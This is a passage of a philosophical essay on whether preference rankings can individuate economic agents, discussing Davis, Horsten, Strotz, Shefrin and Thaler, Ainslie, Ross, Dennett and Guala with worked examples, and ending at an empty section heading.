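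Whether circularity is a defect depends on what we want the criterion to do. A metaphysician who wants to know what events are can learn something from a criterion even if nobody can use it to tell events apart. Davidson's criterion, for example, implies that at most one event could lack both causes and effects. An economist who wants to show that individual people act as independent causes, and that groups do not, needs to tell one agent from several in actual cases. Quine's stricter standard suits that purpose better, although failing to meet it would not show that the economist's criterion is false.

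Another response is to deny that every kind of thing needs a criterion. Leitgeb and Ladyman, in *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology*, argue that nothing beyond a mathematical structure itself has to account for whether places in it are the same or different. For example, a graph can consist of two points with no line between them, even though nothing distinguishes one point from the other. If agents were like this, they could be distinct without differing in any way, but their preferences would play no part in making them distinct.

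### A level-one criterion for agents

We can now state the proposal that rankings identify agents as a level-one criterion. Write ≽ₓ for the ranking of agent x. For agents x and y and a common set of outcomes:

x = y if and only if, for all outcomes a and b, (a ≽ₓ b if and only if a ≽ᵧ b)

"For all" covers outcomes, not agents. If the outcomes are holidays, we can tell a week at the sea from a week in the mountains without knowing anything about who might go. The criterion is therefore not impredicative, which puts it in a better position than Davidson's.

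Davis would point to the subscripts, since the rankings we compare have to be x's own and y's own. But the criterion for sets also mentions x and y on its right-hand side, when it refers to the members of x and the members of y. Every level-one criterion does this, because it states a relation between x and y. If mentioning x and y there were enough to make a criterion circular, the criterion for sets would be circular too. The philosopher Michael Jubien does reject even the criterion for sets, because he thinks a criterion should analyse identity in more basic terms. Horsten replies that identity is itself a basic relation, so no criterion could meet this demand or should be expected to.

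Davis's argument fails as a general objection to criteria that mention the things they compare, because it would also rule out acceptable ones. It is more persuasive as a claim about dependence. A set depends on its members, but the numbers 2 and 3 do not depend on the set that contains them. It is much less clear that an agent depends on its preferences in this way, because a preference seems to need someone to have it. Two agents might always rank options differently even if that difference is not what makes them distinct.

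Impredicativity returns if the outcomes are described by reference to agents. Suppose the hotel guest in room 4 wants the guest in room 4 to have a sea view, the guest who complained at breakfast wants the guest who complained at breakfast to have one, and no guest cares about another guest's view. If these descriptions refer to one guest, there is one ranking, but if they refer to two, the rankings differ because each guest is indifferent to the outcome the other wants. The criterion is satisfied either way, as it was for A and C in Horsten's example. An economist can avoid the problem by describing the outcomes without mentioning any particular person.

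The criterion also meets two of Horsten's conditions. Ranking outcomes alike is an equivalence relation, and it isn't a truth of logic that agents who do so are identical. The doubtful condition is truth, since two different people might rank every outcome the same way. If there were only three holidays to rank, the criterion would allow at most thirteen agents, one for each possible ranking, ties included.

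The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Quine, in which a theory of people has no way to distinguish two people with the same income. Quine suggested that we could reinterpret the theory as being about income groups, so that "has the same income as" would mean "is identical to". A theory that describes tourists only by their rankings of holidays could likewise be reinterpreted as being about thirteen types of tourist. The criterion would then be true of the types but still false of the tourists.

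### A level-two criterion for choosers

Frege's method suggests another approach. Instead of comparing agents, we could compare choice records, which list the options that were available and the ones that somebody chose, without specifying who chose them. A ranking rationalises a record if every choice in the record is a best available choice according to that ranking. For choice records r and s, the criterion would be:

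the chooser of r = the chooser of s if and only if some one ranking rationalises both r and s

The relation on the right-hand side holds between records, just as parallelism holds between lines. We can check it without knowing who made any of the choices, so the criterion isn't circular in the way that worried Quine.

The criterion is plausible only with two restrictions. First, it must exclude ties. A ranking on which everything is equally good rationalises every record, so if ties were allowed, the criterion would imply that one agent has made every choice in history. This would violate another of Carrara and Gaio's requirements, that R must not hold between all things of the kind. Second, it must exclude inconsistent records, such as one in which somebody chooses the sea over the mountains on Monday and the mountains over the sea on Tuesday. No ranking without ties rationalises such a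 record, so the criterion would imply that its chooser is not identical to himself.

The criterion fails even with both restrictions. Let a be a week at the sea, b a week in the mountains, c a cup of tea and d a cup of coffee, and consider three records.

| Record | Available | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | a, b | a |
| r₂ | c, d | c |
| r₃ | a, b | b |

The ranking a, b, c, d, from best to worst, rationalises both r₁ and r₂. The ranking b, a, c, d rationalises both r₂ and r₃. No ranking rationalises both r₁ and r₃, because it would have to put a above b and b above a. By the criterion, r₁ and r₂ have the same chooser, and so do r₂ and r₃, but r₁ and r₃ do not. This is impossible, because identity is transitive. No assignment of choosers to these records satisfies the criterion, so more information about who made the choices would not help.

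Philosophers have met this problem with colour samples, where one may look the same as a second, and the second the same as a third, although the first and third look different. Carrara and Gaio describe several ways to replace a relation that is not transitive with an equivalence relation close to it. Timothy Williamson proposed either adding as few pairs to the relation as possible or removing as few as possible. Rafael De Clercq and Horsten allowed both at once and measured closeness by the total number of changes. For the choice records, the original relation holds between r₁ and r₂ and between r₂ and r₃, and there are five ways to group the records by chooser.

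| Records grouped by chooser | Pairs added | Pairs removed | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁, r₂ and r₃ together | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r₁ and r₂ together, r₃ apart | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r₂ and r₃ together, r₁ apart | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All apart | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| r₁ and r₃ together, r₂ apart | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Three groupings tie for the closest. One puts all the records together, giving a single agent who prefers the sea to the mountains and the mountains to the sea. This approach would also merge nearly everyone else, because the record about tea is compatible with every consistent record that mentions neither drink. The other two groupings each give two agents but differ in which one drank the tea. If three different people made the choices, none of these methods would show it.

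The relation fails to be transitive because the records are so short. If each record contained a choice from every pair of options in a fixed set, at most one ranking without ties could rationalise it, so sharing a ranking would be a transitive relation. But the criterion would again treat two people with the same ranking as one. And to compile such a long record, someone would first have to decide which choices belonged together, which is what the criterion was supposed to determine.

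### Circular, false or impossible to apply

These examples show why it matters whether a criterion is circular or false. We cannot use a circular criterion without already knowing some of the answers it is supposed to provide, but we may be able to get those answers from another kind of information. A waiter who sees one guest complaining at breakfast while another is asleep in room 4 knows that there are two guests, without asking what either of them wants. More information cannot fix a false criterion, such as the rule about choice records, which is false of r₁, r₂ and r₃ whoever made the choices.

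A criterion may also be true and free of circularity but impossible to apply. Suppose the nature of agents guaranteed that no two of them could rank every conceivable outcome alike. The level-one criterion would then be true, but we would have to know agents' complete rankings to use it. Even with only a thousand outcomes, asking an agent to compare every pair would take 499,500 questions.

Horsten's defence can help an economist whose criterion is circular or hard to apply, but not one whose criterion is false. Two agents who rank everything alike are therefore a more serious problem for the level-one criterion than the charge of circularity.

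## Can two agents share a utility function, or one agent have several?

Suppose agents are identical if and only if they rank all outcomes alike. Then it would be impossible for two agents to share a ranking or for one agent to have several. Economists and game theorists routinely model both situations. Their models are a fair test of this preference criterion because nobody designed them to refute it.

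### Teams and divided players

Ann and Ben are planning a weekend away. The weather is equally likely to be hot or cold. Ann packs either summer or winter clothes, and Ben books either a beach hut or a ski lodge. They share a utility function, which assigns 1 to a weekend when both the clothes and the booking suit the weather, and 0 to any other. Ann has seen a perfectly reliable forecast, but Ben hasn't, and she can't reach him. Whatever Ben books has an even chance of being wrong, so their expected utility is at most 1/2. One person who had seen the forecast and did both jobs could expect 1.

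The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner called a group like this a team, meaning that its members share a payoff but have different information. By the preference criterion, Ann and Ben are a single agent. An economist who accepted this would wrongly predict that the weekend always goes well.

Requiring agents to share their information as well as their preferences doesn't save the criterion, because one person can forget what she knew. A woman who reads the forecast in the morning but has forgotten it by noon, when she makes the booking, has the same difficulty as Ann and Ben. Game theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming perfect recall, which means, as Huttegger explains in *On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form*, that a player never forgets something she already knew. But this assumption concerns what one player knows at different decisions,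 so we can't apply it until we know which decisions belong to the same player.

Game theorists also divide a single player into several agents. An information set is a group of points in a game where the same player chooses without knowing which one she has reached, for instance because she hasn't seen an opponent's card. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten 1975) introduced the "agent normal form", in which a separate agent chooses at each information set and has the original player's payoffs. A woman who makes four decisions, each at its own information set, becomes four agents with one utility function. If Ann and Ben make two decisions each and have the same payoffs, the result is again four agents with one utility function, so nobody could recover the number of players from the agent normal form.

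Dividing a player in this way can change what she ought to do. Suppose Ann and Ben both want a hotel room booked tomorrow, and Ann can either ask Ben to book it or book it herself. The theory allows for a small chance of a mistake at each decision. If tomorrow's Ann is a separate agent, and today's Ann expects her to forget one time in a hundred and Ben one time in a thousand, today's Ann should ask Ben. But if Ann is one agent who can decide now what she will do tomorrow, booking the room herself is at least as good as asking Ben, and better if he forgets.

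Blume and Meier (2019) discuss a similar game in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* and point out that a player who hands over the move is more certain of the other player's future choice than of her own. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether tomorrow's Ann is a separate agent from today's Ann. Comparing preferences doesn't help us decide, because today's Ann, tomorrow's Ann and Ben all want the same thing.

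### Two people and one apple

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker went much further than assuming that the members of a team agree. They proposed treating tastes as "stable over time and similar among people", like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On their view, when two people behave differently, an economist should look for differences in the prices they face or in their incomes. If tastes were exactly the same for everyone, there would be only one agent in the whole economy under the preference criterion.

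Stigler and Becker offered this as a hypothesis to be judged by how much it explains, and it may be false. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation* (2014), a field experiment based on their framework, measured risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence, and found that preferences varied considerably between people. Even an economist who accepts the hypothesis does not conclude that there is only one consumer, because each wants things for herself.

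Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only apple. Their preferences are identical when described from their own standpoints, since both rank "I get the apple" above "the other person gets it". By the preference criterion, they are then one agent. If we instead describe the outcomes as allocations, which specify who gets what, Ann ranks "Ann gets the apple" above "Ben gets the apple" and Ben ranks them the other way round, so by the same criterion they are, correctly, two agents.

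But the economist could write down those allocations only after listing Ann and Ben as two people. If the list had ten selfish people, there would be ten allocations, each person would rank a different one first, and the criterion would count ten agents. Suppose the economist forgets to list Carol and Dan, who also want the apple. Carol and Dan are each indifferent between the two allocations, since neither gives them the apple, so the criterion counts them as one agent. It distinguishes selfish people only if the economist has already distinguished them. This is an example of Davis's circle, and it arises from the outcomes, not from the word "own".

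The two descriptions exchange their verdicts if Ben is generous and wants Ann to have the apple.

| | Described from each person's own standpoint | Described as allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Each wants the apple | Same ranking, so one agent | Different rankings, so two agents |
| Both want Ann to have it | Different rankings, so two agents | Same ranking, so one agent |

One might therefore count agents as one only if they agree under both descriptions. This test distinguishes Ann from Ben unless both are indifferent about who gets the apple. Ann prefers getting it herself exactly when she prefers that Ann get it, and Ben prefers getting it himself exactly when he prefers that Ben get it. But to apply the test, we have to know that the person who calls himself "I" in one ranking is the person named Ben in the other, and neither ranking contains that fact about identity.

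Another solution is to describe the outcomes by place. If Ann is sitting on the left and Ben on the right, Ann wants the apple to end up on the left and Ben wants it on the right. These rankings differ, and we can describe them without mentioning either person. But if Ann and Ben change seats, Ben will want the apple on the left, as Ann did before, so by the criterion the earlier Ann and the later Ben are the same agent. We could instead describe the outcomes by which body gets the apple. That gives the right answer before and after the move, but it requires us to tell the bodies apart first, and then we no longer need the preferences to tell the agents apart.

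The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that what people want for themselves is best understood as a property. Ann and Ben, for example, both want to have the property of getting the apple. This explains how everyone could have the same tastes and still compete for the same goods. It also explains why shared tastes can't distinguish people, since Ann and Ben must already be different people for both of them to want the same property.

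### One person with several rankings

The opposite problem comes from people whose preferences conflict with one another. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who has a fixed stock to consume by time T. At date τ, this person chooses the plan that maximises

∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt

where C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the utility it gives at that time, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from the present. Strotz showed that the person will always confirm the original plan on reconsidering it if and only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means that each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

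Other weights can produce reversals. Suppose a woman divides the value of a reward D days away by 1 + D, and must choose between 60 on Friday and 100 on Saturday.

| Day of evaluation | Value of 60 on Friday | Value of 100 on Saturday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 20 | 25 | Saturday |
| Thursday | 30 | 33.3 | Saturday |
| Friday | 60 | 50 | Friday |

On Thursday she would pay to make sure she waits until Saturday. Strotz called this precommitment and said he did it himself by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Someone who can't precommit may instead choose the best plan she will actually carry out.

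Strotz described a man who abandons yesterday's plan as "a different person with a new discount function", and wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared such a man to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the income from an estate until he dies at the end of the year and the next brother takes over. If the man is literally a series of different people, then when he saves for old age he is choosing how much to give to someone else.

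But the woman in the table has changed less than it seems. Every day, she prefers 100 in two days to 60 in one day, and 60 now to 100 tomorrow. Her ranking reverses on Friday only if we describe the rewards by date instead of relative to the present. The choice of description matters here just as it did with the apple, except that "now" takes the place of "I".

The criterion gives strange results if we describe outcomes by date. Strotz thought that most people are born with weights that produce reversals, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently. A child would then be a succession of agents, and learning to save would turn her into a single lasting one. It is more natural to say that one person learned to save.

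Shefrin and Thaler's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978) objects that Strotz described preferences that change over time, whereas self-control involves a conflict at a single time. It divides a person into a planner and a series of "doers", one for each period. The doer for period t has a utility function Zₜ(cₜ), which depends only on consumption in that period. The planner's utility function, V(Z₁, …, Z_T), depends on the utilities of all the doers. If each utility function belongs to a separate agent, a person modelled over T periods contains T + 1 agents, and the number of agents depends on how long the modeller makes each period. A model of one year would contain thirteen agents with monthly periods and fifty-three with weekly ones.

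Shefrin and Thaler claimed only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences, and they compared a person to an organisation. The doers in their model share a budget and a planner who takes all of them into account. A household with a joint bank account and one parent in charge of it could have the same structure. The mathematics therefore doesn't show why the doers make up one person while the members of the household are several people.

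Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, compared a smoker trying to quit to two people competing for control, one who wants to stay healthy and another who "adores tobacco". But conflicting desires don't require two rankings, since a tourist may want both warmth and quiet and still have a single ranking of holidays that takes account of both. Better evidence for two rankings is that smokers act against their own later choices, for instance by carrying no cigarettes so that they have to borrow them.

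Even then, it is doubtful that there are two agents. A discussion of Schelling's work in the Partisan Review (1984) points out that successive selves cannot sit down to negotiate, and that a man cannot legally have his overeating self locked up on a "fat farm" against his will. If the dieter and the overeater were separate agents, one would be trying to imprison the other. But we ordinarily think the law is protecting one man's freedom to change his mind.

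The psychiatrist George Ainslie took the comparison with several people furthest, suggesting in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that an individual is more like a population of bargaining agents than a hierarchy under one command. There is good evidence for the underlying conflict. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie 2012) reviews experiments in which people and pigeons prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are distant, but switch to the smaller one as it approaches. Some animals will peck a key just to avoid having the choice later. In these experiments, value falls roughly as it does in the table above, along what Ainslie calls a hyperbolic curve.

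The bargaining works through precedent. Suppose the woman in the table faces the same choice every week, and on Friday she regards it as a test case that predicts what she will do on later Fridays. She then compares two series of rewards, valuing each reward as before:

- Taking 60 on each of seven Fridays is worth 60 + 60/8 + 60/15 + … + 60/43, or about 79.4.
- Waiting for 100 on each of seven Saturdays is worth 100/2 + 100/9 + 100/16 + … + 100/44, or about 80.0.

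She now prefers to wait, although she would take the 60 if she considered this Friday alone. She still discounts in the same way, and no separate faculty of willpower has intervened. Ainslie acknowledges that we can therefore no longer predict a unique preference from a person's incentives. The same woman at the same moment can rank the options in two ways, depending on whether she sees her choice as a precedent. It would be odd to say that a second agent appears when she sees it as one.

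The argument from precedent also assumes that she will face the later choices herself. If someone else were going to choose next Friday and collect the reward, she would ordinarily have no such reason to wait. Bargaining between interests therefore can't explain what makes those interests hers, even if it explains how a person achieves self-control.

### When preferences change

Suppose Ann has always preferred the sea to the mountains, but now prefers the mountains. An economist could say that she is the same agent with new preferences, that a new agent has replaced the old one, or that her deeper preferences are the same and only her circumstances have changed.

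We can't tell from the rankings alone which account is right. Davis, quoted by Luchini and Teschl, wrote in 2003 that if preferences can change, it is difficult to tell a changed individual from different individuals. For example, suppose a husband and wife will share a reward of either 60 on Friday or 100 on Saturday. For each day of delay, the wife multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 and the husband multiplies it by 0.2. The household chooses the reward with the higher total value to the two of them.

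| | 60 on Friday | 100 on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Wife, on Thursday | 54 | 81 |
| Husband, on Thursday | 12 | 4 |
| Total on Thursday | 66 | 85 |
| Wife, on Friday | 60 | 90 |
| Husband, on Friday | 60 | 20 |
| Total on Friday | 120 | 110 |

The wife wants to wait on both days, and the husband never does. Yet on Thursday the household prefers Saturday's reward, and on Friday it prefers Friday's, exactly like the woman who divides by 1 + D. An economist who saw only this reversal could not tell whether it came from one person changing her mind or from two people with fixed but different preferences. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2012) treat both cases as versions of one problem, asking whether a group can combine different preferences and still act consistently over time. The group can be a household, a firm, or several motives within one agent.

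Ross (2006), in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, argues that in the mathematics of modern economics an agent is anything whose behaviour fits a few consistency axioms, for as long as it does so. On this view, an agent ends when its preferences change, so a human being can become a new agent whenever hers do. Ross does not mean that a new human being appears, since he distinguishes economic agents from selves, which he thinks people develop through the stories they and others tell about them. He considers an insect a better example of a single economic agent than a person, because it doesn't appear to reverse its preferences during its life.

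This is a coherent way to use the word "agent", but it doesn't let us reliably re-identify agents by their preferences. Suppose Ann prefers the sea in June, the mountains in July and the sea again in August. If the same ranking always means the same agent, June's agent stops existing in July and returns in August. If Ben ranks every holiday in July just as Ann did in June, Ben in July is the same agent as Ann in June. To avoid these results, we would have to compare only the successive rankings of one human being, whom we must identify by something other than those rankings.

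Treating every change in preferences as a replacement of the agent also makes ordinary planning hard to understand. Shefrin and Thaler ask what a man should buy if he prefers fish to meat when he shops in the afternoon but knows he will prefer meat at dinner. If a new agent will eat the dinner, the man is shopping for someone else. More plausibly, he has a reason to buy meat because he will eat it himself.

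Stigler and Becker deny that the preferences have changed. In their theory, people use market goods, time and skill to produce the things they want for their own sake. Someone who listens to music is producing music appreciation, M, which depends on the time she spends listening and on her musical skill, which increases with past listening. If an hour of listening produces one unit of M for a beginner and two units for an experienced listener, each unit takes the experienced listener half as much time. She therefore consumes more of it, although her ranking of combinations of M and other things is the same as when she was a beginner.

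With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces a person's capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria requires more heroin. The user may then take more and more heroin while getting less euphoria, again without any change in taste. Stigler and Becker think this explains addiction better than a change in taste does. But whether the preferences stay the same depends on how they are described, since the listener's ranking of hours of music against hours of tennis may well have changed. Nobody can directly observe a stock of musical or euphoric capital, so an economist can assume it has changed whenever a change in taste would otherwise be the obvious explanation.

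Davis considered the theory standard economics' best attempt to find something lasting in the individual, namely fixed preferences and accumulated skills. He still thought it failed, because people learn from others what is worth appreciating, so their skills incorporate other people's values. Luchini and Teschl reply that this capital is simply a good that a person possesses, and that one can follow the individual over time only through changes in its stock.

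A simpler objection is that Stigler and Becker's permanent preferences are the same for everyone. If having them makes Ann today the same agent as Ann last year, it also makes her the same agent as Ben. An economist can avoid this by supposing that each person has different permanent preferences, but then has to give up Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes do not differ importantly between people.

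That leaves the ordinary view that Ann is the same agent with new preferences. Luchini and Teschl defend it by distinguishing numerical from qualitative identity. Two copies of a book are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct. A tree is numerically identical to the sapling it grew from, although it has few of the sapling's qualities. They argue that Davis is looking for a quality that never changes, when the interesting question is how someone remains numerically the same while her qualities change.

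Davis answers that he never required all of a person's qualities to stay the same, only those that identify her. This is consistent, since Ann could keep her fingerprints while changing her mind about the sea. But it doesn't show that any quality has to stay the same, and it doesn't help an economist who identifies Ann by her ranking, which has changed.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, explain why the question matters for policy. Economists who want to help people act on their best preferences often ask which of a person's successive selves should have authority over the others. Mitrouchev and Buonomo argue that one must first show that these selves are one individual, because otherwise the economist is comparing the welfare of different people. They require an informative criterion of identity over time to meet three conditions:

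- It must not mean the same as the identity it is supposed to explain.
- It must be logically possible for two things to fail it.
- It must not presuppose the identity it is supposed to establish.

"Has the same ranking as" meets all three, so the trouble with using it to re-identify people is that it gives the wrong answers.

Luchini and Teschl suggest replacing the fixed criterion with one that can change over time, and adding a process that links one moment to the next. Davis objects that a single principle of development would still be unchanging. This disagreement is largely about words, and Davis says he is sympathetic to the general idea. Specifying the process in terms of preferences alone is a harder problem.

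The natural proposal is that an agent survives small changes in its ranking. Suppose a small change swaps two neighbouring holidays. Three such changes can completely reverse a ranking:

1. Sea, mountains, home becomes mountains, sea, home.
2. Mountains, sea, home becomes mountains, home, sea.
3. Mountains, home, sea becomes home, mountains, sea.

Swaps like these can turn any ranking without ties into any other such ranking. Identity is transitive, so if rankings that differ only slightly always belonged to the same agent, everyone with a ranking without ties would be the same agent. To avoid this, we have to add that the later ranking developed out of the earlier one, as when Ann comes to love the mountains after a week of walking there. If we specify only that the development took place within one agent, we violate Mitrouchev and Buonomo's third condition. Otherwise we have to describe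 a causal process, which we cannot infer from the two rankings.

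## Does it help to let the modeller decide what counts as an agent?

An economist can avoid these difficulties by listing the agents first and giving them utility functions afterwards. Ross defends this approach, in which an agent is just an entry in the economist's index, or list. The economist chooses the entries for each analysis, and should judge the choice by how well the resulting model predicts and how well it fits with other established models.

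### Entries in an index

Suppose two hotels compete for guests on the same beach. An economist labels them 1 and 2, writes π₁ and π₂ for their profits, and gives each a utility function:

u₁(π₁, π₂) = π₁

u₂(π₁, π₂) = π₂

The two functions differ only in their labels. Ross thinks a market is competitive to the extent that its participants are alike in this way and have the same budgets and strategies. Both hotels value profit, so only their labels make them distinct in the model. Ross calls the claim that i ≠ j "primitive", meaning that the model does not explain it. The labels could stand for anything until someone applies the model.

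An index also works in the cases where the preference criterion failed. Ann and Ben, who planned a weekend with a shared utility function, are two entries with the same function. If a woman's ranking reverses between Thursday and Friday, the economist can list her once, with a function that depends on the day, or list her separately for each day.

Which agents belong on the list depends on what the economist is studying. Ross regards it as almost true by definition that competition takes place between distinct units, and an agent is whatever kind of unit is best for modelling that competition. In most applied work the units are firms or households, and in international economics they are often countries. Since the 1960s, for example, economists have used a "gravity" equation to predict trade between two countries from their incomes, their populations and the distance between them. Trade theorists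 did not accept the equation as proper theory until they could derive it from rational choice. The choosers in that derivation were countries, and nobody then demanded that economists break each country down into firms or people.

When a unit behaves inconsistently, economists often break it down into parts. They replace a firm with a chief executive and shareholders who want different things, or a household with a husband and wife. Ross thinks the best argument against him is that this practice suggests people were the real agents all along. He replies that the argument would succeed only if economists trusted a successful model of individual people over a successful model of anything else, and he finds no such habit in their work.

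In his 2006 paper, Ross writes that the theory requires only that agents can be "analytically distinguished from one another". Human beings therefore have no special claim to be agents. Ross thinks they are more like countries than like insects, because their preferences change more than an insect's. He also counts starfish, which have no brain, as "perfectly respectable agents" because they pursue prey and flee from predators sensibly.

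### Preference, consumption and agency together

Ross also denies that economists have to define agents before they can talk about preferences, or the other way round. He treats preference, consumption and agency as a "collective conceptual primitive", a group of ideas that economists introduce together without defining any of them first. Modern geometry similarly introduces points and lines together, without defining either first, through axioms that relate the two, such as that exactly one line passes through any two distinct points.

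Ross includes agency in the group for a practical reason. Economists already need the ideas of preference and consumption, and could hardly make general sense of either without something that prefers and consumes, so they lose little by accepting agency too.

This answers the charge of circular definition. Davis assumed that an individual is distinct from others because it has its own preferences, and Ross does not. Hotel 1's utility function is its "own" only in the sense that the economist assigned it to label 1, and labels 1 and 2 were different before either had a function. The comparison with geometry is limited, however, because the axioms of consistent choice apply to each agent separately and so are compatible with any number of agents. Treating the three ideas as a group explains how they fit together, but not how many agents there are.

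Davis (2007) raises a different objection in *Review of Economic Theory and Cognitive Science by Don Ross*. Ross's 2005 book argued that parts of a person are economic agents although the whole person is not. Davis replies that calling these parts agents because they have utility functions begs the question, since Ross defines an agent as something with a utility function. He thinks Ross should first show that the parts are agents and only then give them utility functions.

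Ross can fairly answer that he is free to define a technical term. Whether a group of neurons behaves consistently enough to have a utility function is still a factual question, and the answer could be no. But he can't then conclude from his definition that these parts are the real agents and the person is not, only that they meet a condition that the person fails.

### Where the index comes from

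Ross counts a system as an agent if its behaviour is consistent enough, but to check this we must already know which behaviour is its own. If we mixed up the bookings of two hotels, we might find inconsistencies that neither hotel was responsible for.

In practice, economists take this information from outside the theory. They can identify a firm by its accounts and a household by its address, and the rules of a game specify which moves belong to which player. Davis allows that we might tell insects apart genetically, but he is more doubtful about the parts of a person. Neuroscientists have found that functions can move from one area of the brain to another and change in the process, which makes it hard to say what counts as one module. We can distinguish short-range from long-range interests by their time frames, but this doesn't help much to distinguish one short-range interest from another.

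Ross's later work also depends on information of this kind. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Models of Risk Preferences*, warn economists against pooling choices made by different people. They imagine a sample in which a third of the people give too much weight to a gamble's worst outcomes, a third to its best and a third to neither. An economist who fitted a single function to all their choices could reach the common conclusion that everyone gives too much weight to both, though nobody in the sample does. Harrison and Ross recommend estimating each person's preferences separately. This is good advice, but an experimenter can follow it only by recording who made each choice, which is easy in a laboratory because people can be told apart by their bodies.

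Ross avoids Davis's circle by giving up the idea that utility functions distinguish agents. The index distinguishes them instead, usually by the same bodies, addresses and rules that economists would have used without the theory.

### Judging an index by its predictions

Ross need not accept that the index is just borrowed from common sense, because he thinks a good index is justified by the predictions it supports. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. We take this stance towards something when we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what is rational given them. Dennett points out in *Real Patterns* (1991) that we can easily predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him, but we could never work this out by tracing the light into his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

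Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule, to illustrate how such a description can introduce new objects. A five-cell pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, although no cell moves. Someone who describes gliders as well as cells can make quick, slightly risky predictions, and can report that there is one glider fewer after another pattern destroys one. What we count may also depend on our purposes. In an example that Dennett takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird hunts insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants.

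If agents are like gliders, they can be real even though we notice them only when we describe the world in a certain way. But the comparison helps Ross only in part. A pattern is a glider because of its shape, but two gliders can have exactly the same shape, and we count them as two because they are in different places on the grid.

Guala's *Preferences* gives further reasons not to restrict agents to human beings. He argues that a preference is a disposition, like fragility, except that its effects also depend on beliefs. We can know that a dropped vase will break without knowing what holds it together, and different materials can be fragile for different reasons. Likewise, many kinds of "decision unit" can have preferences. Laboratory mice that have to work for different types of water follow a well-defined demand curve, and hermit crabs given electric shocks are more reluctant to leave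 a good shell than a poor one. Guala compares preference to force in physics, an abstract concept that covers both gravity and electromagnetism even though they work differently.

One of his examples is a family on holiday. Vince prefers the mountains and Margie prefers the sea, so they have a rule of spending half their holidays in each place. The family's utility function, unlike Vince's or Margie's, treats the two as perfect complements, so we can write it as the smaller of the number of weeks at the sea and the number in the mountains. Suppose the family has 2,400 to spend and a week in either place costs 600. It will book two weeks in each. If the price of a week in the mountains rises to 1,000, it will book a week and a half in each. An economist who treats the family as a single agent can predict this without knowing what Vince or Margie wants.

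Guala's decision units do not always meet Ross's conditions for being agents. In another example, three members of a hiring committee rank the candidates as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Second member | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Third member | Jones | Brown | Smith |

A three-member committee votes on two candidates at a time and prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith, each by two votes to one. Guala treats the committee as a decision unit with intransitive preferences that result from its voting rule. Ross can tolerate a few local contradictions, but he argues that we should stop regarding a system as an agent if contradictions run through all its behaviour, because we could have no evidence that it was pursuing goals. He would presumably treat the three members as the agents instead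 of the committee.

Ross also argues, in his 2005 book, that agents with cyclical preferences will lose everything and disappear from the market. Davis objects that something could act as an agent for a long time while following principles that will eventually destroy it. A committee that hires one lecturer a year is in little danger of ruin. So whether the index should contain one entry or three depends partly on how much inconsistency the economist will accept, and the committee's behaviour doesn't settle that.

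### Two indexes that predict equally well

An economist could also list Vince and Margie as two agents who have agreed to divide their holidays equally. This index gives the same predictions as the single entry for the family, for any prices and budget. Is there then any fact about how many agents there are?

Dennett discusses a similar tie. Jones and Brown bet on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and allows for only a few. Both get rich. Brown may say his pattern is the real one, but Jones can reply that an illusory pattern would have left him broke. Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for saying that one is right and the other wrong.

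The tie over the family is easier to break, because the two indexes give the same predictions only for joint holidays. If Margie has to stay at home one year, an economist who listed two agents will expect Vince to go to the mountains, while one who listed the family as a single agent will still expect equal time in each place. So two indexes may fit all the bookings so far and yet give different predictions for new circumstances, and Ross can use such differences to choose between them.

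New evidence sometimes counts against an index. Ross describes a proposal that divided a person into two agents in different brain regions, one of which discounted future rewards more steeply than the other. Paul Glimcher and colleagues then produced brain scans that they believed refuted the idea that different regions discount at different rates. The modeller's choice is therefore not arbitrary. Endorsing a book by Davis, Ross described agent identities as an aspect of the world about which economists must make modelling choices.

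But Ross does not expect evidence to leave just one index. Following Ainslie, we can divide a smoker who is trying to quit into two competing interests, one in smoking now and the other in giving up for good. A neuroscientist may divide her into groups of neurons. Ross denies that there is a unique way of dividing a person into agents, and thinks these two divisions need not match. An interest in scratching an itch, for example, lasts only as long as the itch, whereas the neurons remain. If both divisions support good predictions, he will keep both, and the number of agents in the smoker will depend on which model we are using.

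One could object that equal predictive success shows only that we can't find out the true number of agents. This would be persuasive if we had some other reason to think there was a true number. In the family's case, we know there are two people, whichever index we prefer. But this is consistent with the single entry, since one household can contain two people, just as one pack contains fifty-two cards. With the smoker's interests and neurons, it is hard to see what further fact there would be about the number of agents.

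A preference for simpler models wouldn't settle the matter either. If Vince and Margie always agreed about holidays, one utility function would predict their bookings as well as two identical ones, and more simply. We would then count one agent, although either spouse might start to disagree tomorrow. That may be acceptable if we only want to predict their bookings, but not if, like Davis, we want to know whether individual people act as independent causes.

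### Rocks, tables and incomes

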